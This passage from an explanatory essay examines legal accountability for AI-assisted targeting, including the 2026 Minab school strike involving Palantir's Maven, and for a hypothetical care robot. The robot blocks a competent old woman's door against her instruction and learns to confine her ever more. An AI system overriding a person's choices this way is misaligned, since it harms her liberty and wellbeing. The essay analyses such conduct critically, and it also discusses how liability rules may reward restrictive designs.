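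Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if forces under their effective control commit a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is close to negligence. But this liability depends on a subordinate's crime, and a weapon can't commit one because it has no intentions. A general who does nothing after learning that a captain is deliberately sending autonomous weapons against villages can be liable under this rule, but the captain can't be liable under it for what the weapons do.

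Some lawyers have proposed stretching the doctrine of command responsibility to treat the weapon as a subordinate. A commander would then be guilty of a massacre for negligently failing to foresee it, which seems too harsh. The commander's duty to punish the subordinate would also make no sense when the subordinate is a machine. I think a separate offence of recklessly releasing an inadequately tested weapon would be better, because it describes what such a commander did wrong.

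### When a state is responsible

A state is responsible for any conduct of its armed forces that breaches its international obligations. A weapon's autonomy makes little difference, because an attack that soldiers launch is the state's conduct even if no soldier chose the target.

Views differ on whether an honest mistake breaches the law. On a strict view, a state that attacks a civilian building has broken the rule against doing so, whatever its officers believed. On a more lenient view, it has broken the law only if the mistake was unreasonable or its forces neglected the required precautions. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, accepts that nobody should be criminally liable without acting wilfully, and that states answer only for wrongful acts. Together these standards leave a loophole for accidents, and Crootof has long argued for a way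 to compensate the civilians harmed.

Even when a state has clearly broken the law, its victims seldom have a court to go to. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and national courts normally treat foreign states as immune from claims about what their armies did. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead without admitting legal liability. The families received this settlement only because their government had pursued the case.

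### Why arms makers rarely pay

Relatives of the passengers also sued the American government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. According to Crootof, Aegis had marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and the crew deferred to the system even though a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane. An American appeals court rejected the case in 1992. Congress had exempted the government from claims over combat in wartime, and the court decided that allowing suits against the contractors would defeat the purpose of that exemption.

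Contractors have another defence, from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a military helicopter. A maker isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The court reasoned that the military has to make trade-offs between safety and effectiveness, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government anyway.

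That defence fits a helicopter better than a weapon that learns. If the weapon has learned that aerials on a roof mean a radar crew, no official approved that rule. But the exemption for combat would probably still protect the maker. Crootof writes that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the costs of defects in military products.

Suppliers can be criminally liable when they know what their customers are doing. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat for selling chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government, which used them to make mustard gas. A company that sells carelessly made targeting software to an army knows much less about any particular crime, and the International Criminal Court can't try companies.

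### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 175.

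The American forces were using the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to the Pentagon's description, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes routes and munitions. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents within Maven, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

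The error predated the software's involvement. American records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter summarising a Bloomberg investigation, that by then satellite images already showed a football pitch and playground markings.

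People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. EconoTimes, relaying their account, reports that the system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some of them expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't.

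No specialist in civilian harm assessed the school before the strike. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper check took half an hour (an invented figure), one person would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over a week.

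A person seems to have approved the strike, though nobody has said publicly who it was or what they looked at. American doctrine leaves the decision to commanders and makes "target vetting", a check on the underlying intelligence, optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did this check. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

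In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and said that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new images or searching the internet. Bloomberg later emphasized Maven's role more. The two accounts can both be true, because people entered the false description and failed to correct it, and the software passed it on in a ranked list faster than anyone could check.

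Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to Erfan. The feature shows that such a check was feasible, but adding it isn't an admission of fault. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of an earlier defect, so that companies won't be afraid to make repairs.

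The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Before the strike, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That warning didn't cover summarising documents for people who choose targets.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Bloomberg had reported in October that officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until the findings are published, outsiders can't check most of what the anonymous sources say about Maven.

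### A crime, a breach or an accident?

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which aren't legally binding.

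The missiles hit what someone aimed them at, but that doesn't settle whether anyone intended to attack a school. Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the crime would require the attackers to have directed the strike at a civilian object "with the required degree of knowledge". An officer who believed the building was a naval facility meant to hit the building but not a school. Under the Rome Statute, such a mistake is a defence because it removes the intent. The mission's investigators said that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Recklessness might be enough under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach but probably not at the ICC.

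The ICC is unlikely to decide the matter, since neither Iran nor the United States had joined it when the missiles struck. An American court martial could try the officers instead. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests dereliction of duty as a more realistic charge than a war crime, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it. Past practice gives the families little reason to expect a prosecution. After an American aircraft killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none.

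The case that the United States breached the law of war is stronger than the case that any individual committed a crime. Boothby thinks the attack appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects. Those rules bind all states in the war, even though the United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage at which software helps to classify them. A commander who approves a target list can't meet that duty by assuming that the list is right.

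Under the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it is not. The presumption had no effect in Minab because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody with the power to stop the strike had any doubt. When software presents an old error as a new recommendation, it removes the doubt that the rule depends on.

### The human who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputations of the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

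An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, had been looking away from the road. Investigators criticised her inattention, but they also found that Uber's software did not allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and that Uber had supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

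She wasn't innocent, and neither is an officer who approves a target without looking at it. But a case against the last person in the chain can end the search for others who are responsible. If the Pentagon eventually names one officer who approved the strike on Minab, that officer may well deserve some blame. Other people, however, decided to hit 1,000 targets in a day, to cut the team that looked for schools and to leave two databases unconnected, though none of those decisions concerned a particular building.

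Hudson describes how each party can shift responsibility to another. Palantir can say it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon can say the software only supports decisions, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked. Each statement may be true. This is the philosophers' problem of many hands again, but in law a prosecutor has to choose a defendant and prove what that person knew.

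Missing records make fault harder to establish. An American strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. According to Airwars, the military now says it can't tell whether that strike was AI-assisted. Without a record of what its software recommended, an army can't establish whether a careful officer would have noticed the mistake.

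### What Geneva decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, its member states gave the UN group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will then recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

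Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

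Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. It is a step forward, because the group previously had no mandate to draft rules on this scale, but the same two countries can block the text again in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The text would be stronger, but the armies most likely to use the weapons would not join. Even without them, a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell or defend.

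Neither route would have covered the strike on Minab, because the instrument concerns autonomous weapons. Maven only recommended a target, and a person apparently approved it. A state could therefore comply fully with a treaty on autonomous weapons and still bomb a school from a target list that nobody had time to read.

### Human control on paper

The UN experts' 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise control before launch by limiting the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. Under the draft, states should also keep a responsible human chain of command, train the people who use the weapons, and investigate suspected violations.

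The commander of the weapon that destroyed the city had set an area and the kinds of target, which would have met some of the draft's requirements. The attack would have violated the draft only if "context-appropriate" rules out an area containing a city. Somebody has to decide that in advance, and the phrase gives little guidance.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, uses a similar phrase, requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, and requires those who use such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. It is an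 internal policy that a later secretary can rewrite, and it gives victims no right to sue.

One proposal consistent with both documents is to record, for each launch, one officer's name, the limits that officer set and the test results they had seen. The record should also include the names of whoever set the pace of the attacks and whoever certified the software, so that the officer isn't blamed for what others controlled. After a disaster, investigators could then compare what each person knew with what each could have changed.

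### What a care provider owes the woman at the door

The old woman at her front door has better legal options than the families in the city, although she has suffered much less. In England, a registered care agency must get her consent to her care, use safe equipment, and protect her from improper treatment, including unnecessary or disproportionate restraint. The regulator can act against an agency that breaks these rules, and in some cases prosecute it. If a council arranged or paid for the care, the agency must usually respect her human rights as a public body must, so the law on deprivation of liberty may also help her.

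None of these duties applies to her daughter, who may have bought the robot online. But anyone who intentionally confines another person without lawful authority commits the civil wrong of false imprisonment. The woman wouldn't have to prove that she was hurt. An honest belief that she was safer indoors wouldn't be a defence, since she has capacity and told the robot to move. But her claim would fail if she could easily have left by a back door, because the robot would only have obstructed her.

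It is hard to identify who intended to confine her in particular. The most obvious defendant is an agency that switched on the door-blocking function knowing what it did. The manufacturer wrote the rule for thousands of customers and had never heard of her. But a man who sets a trap on a public path intends to catch whoever comes along, and a court could reason the same way about a rule that closes the door on anyone who scores too high. The manufacturer could reply that the agency chose to use the rule in this flat, and the law on this is unsettled.

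### Broken hips and lost walks

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without anyone having to prove carelessness. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers argued about whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one expressly covers software, updates and digital services that a product depends on. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative. England isn't bound by the new directive and still has a 1987 Act based on the old one.

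A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the people the product is meant for and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. This learning would matter in the case of the robot that lowers its threshold after each stumble until it never lets the woman out. If the defect came from software that the manufacturer still controlled, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by saying that the robot was harmless when it left the factory.

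A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if either is probable but the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. The families in Minab have no comparable way to get the Pentagon's report.

However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, not the loss of liberty itself. The woman may have a claim under it if she trips over the robot and breaks her wrist, or if months of confinement cause a diagnosed depression, but not if the only harm is that she misses her sister's funeral.

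This gives manufacturers an unfortunate incentive to build robots that keep people in. In the earlier illustration, a robot that blocked her 60 riskiest outings prevented two falls but also stopped 58 outings that would have been harmless. The manufacturer of a robot that let her go might face two claims for broken bones, and the directive allows a court to treat a safety product as defective because it failed to prevent harm. The manufacturer of a robot that kept her in would usually face no claims. The manufacturer of the more permissive robot could answer that nobody is entitled to expect a machine to imprison them, which seems right, but a cautious company might still choose the more restrictive design to avoid the dispute.

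In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to prove fault when AI caused harm, which might have included violations of fundamental rights. It dropped the proposal in 2025. The woman therefore still depends on national law to claim for a lost walk.

### Safety rules for the robot

Other European rules apply before anyone gets hurt. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027 and covers many mobile robots. If a robot uses machine learning to perform a safety function and its behaviour can change, an independent body will have to assess it before sale. Such a robot must not act beyond the task and space its makers defined, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

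Machinery generally also needs an emergency stop. At the blocked door, this might make things worse, because the robot could stop in the doorway and keep blocking it. The Regulation requires makers to prevent people from getting trapped inside a machine, or to give them a way to call for help, but it has no equivalent rule for a machine that traps people in their own homes. A sensible rule for care robots would require the stop button to make the robot release whatever it is holding and leave the exit clear, as long as that is safe for the person.

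The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in products that need independent assessment. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design them so that people can oversee and override them. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to AI in such products from August 2027, and the Commission later proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so they won't protect the woman this winter. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits the vulnerability of old or disabled people to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban might cover a robot that frightened her into staying indoors with false warnings, but probably not one that only stood in her way.

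The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. It may require a European manufacturer to let a person override a care robot, but it doesn't require the same for a missile.

### Could she sue the robot?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons, and a company has no mind of its own either. Legal personhood determines who can own property, make contracts and owe debts. Granting it to a robot wouldn't imply that the robot could do wrong in the moral sense.

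More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that there was no need for such a status. Utah went further in 2024 and barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The best objection is practical. A robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If the manufacturer put €10,000 in the robot's account and the woman's injuries cost €200,000, she would be €190,000 short, and the manufacturer could argue that the robot was the right defendant. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but a law can require the manufacturer to buy insurance without making the robot a person.

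### The remedies compared

The table assumes that the commander in the destroyed city was an American officer, and that the woman lives in England or, for the claim against the maker, in the EU.

| Who might answer | Families in the destroyed city | The woman at the blocked door |
|---|---|---|
| The person who used the machine | A criminal trial if there was intent or, in some courts, recklessness | A claim for false imprisonment |
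| Those above that person | Command responsibility, only if a subordinate committed a crime | A claim against the care agency, and action by its regulator |
| The maker | Almost certainly nothing | Compensation for injury without proof of fault, but not for lost liberty alone |
| The state | Compensation if their own government obtains it, or a voluntary payment | A human rights claim if a public body arranged her care |
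| Access to evidence | Whatever the army chooses to publish | A court can order disclosure |

The families' best chance is a claim against the state, because nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking. But they can't bring that claim themselves in any court likely to hear it. The woman can bring hers, although for an afternoon indoors she might win only a small sum and an order to change the robot's settings, and she may care more about the order.
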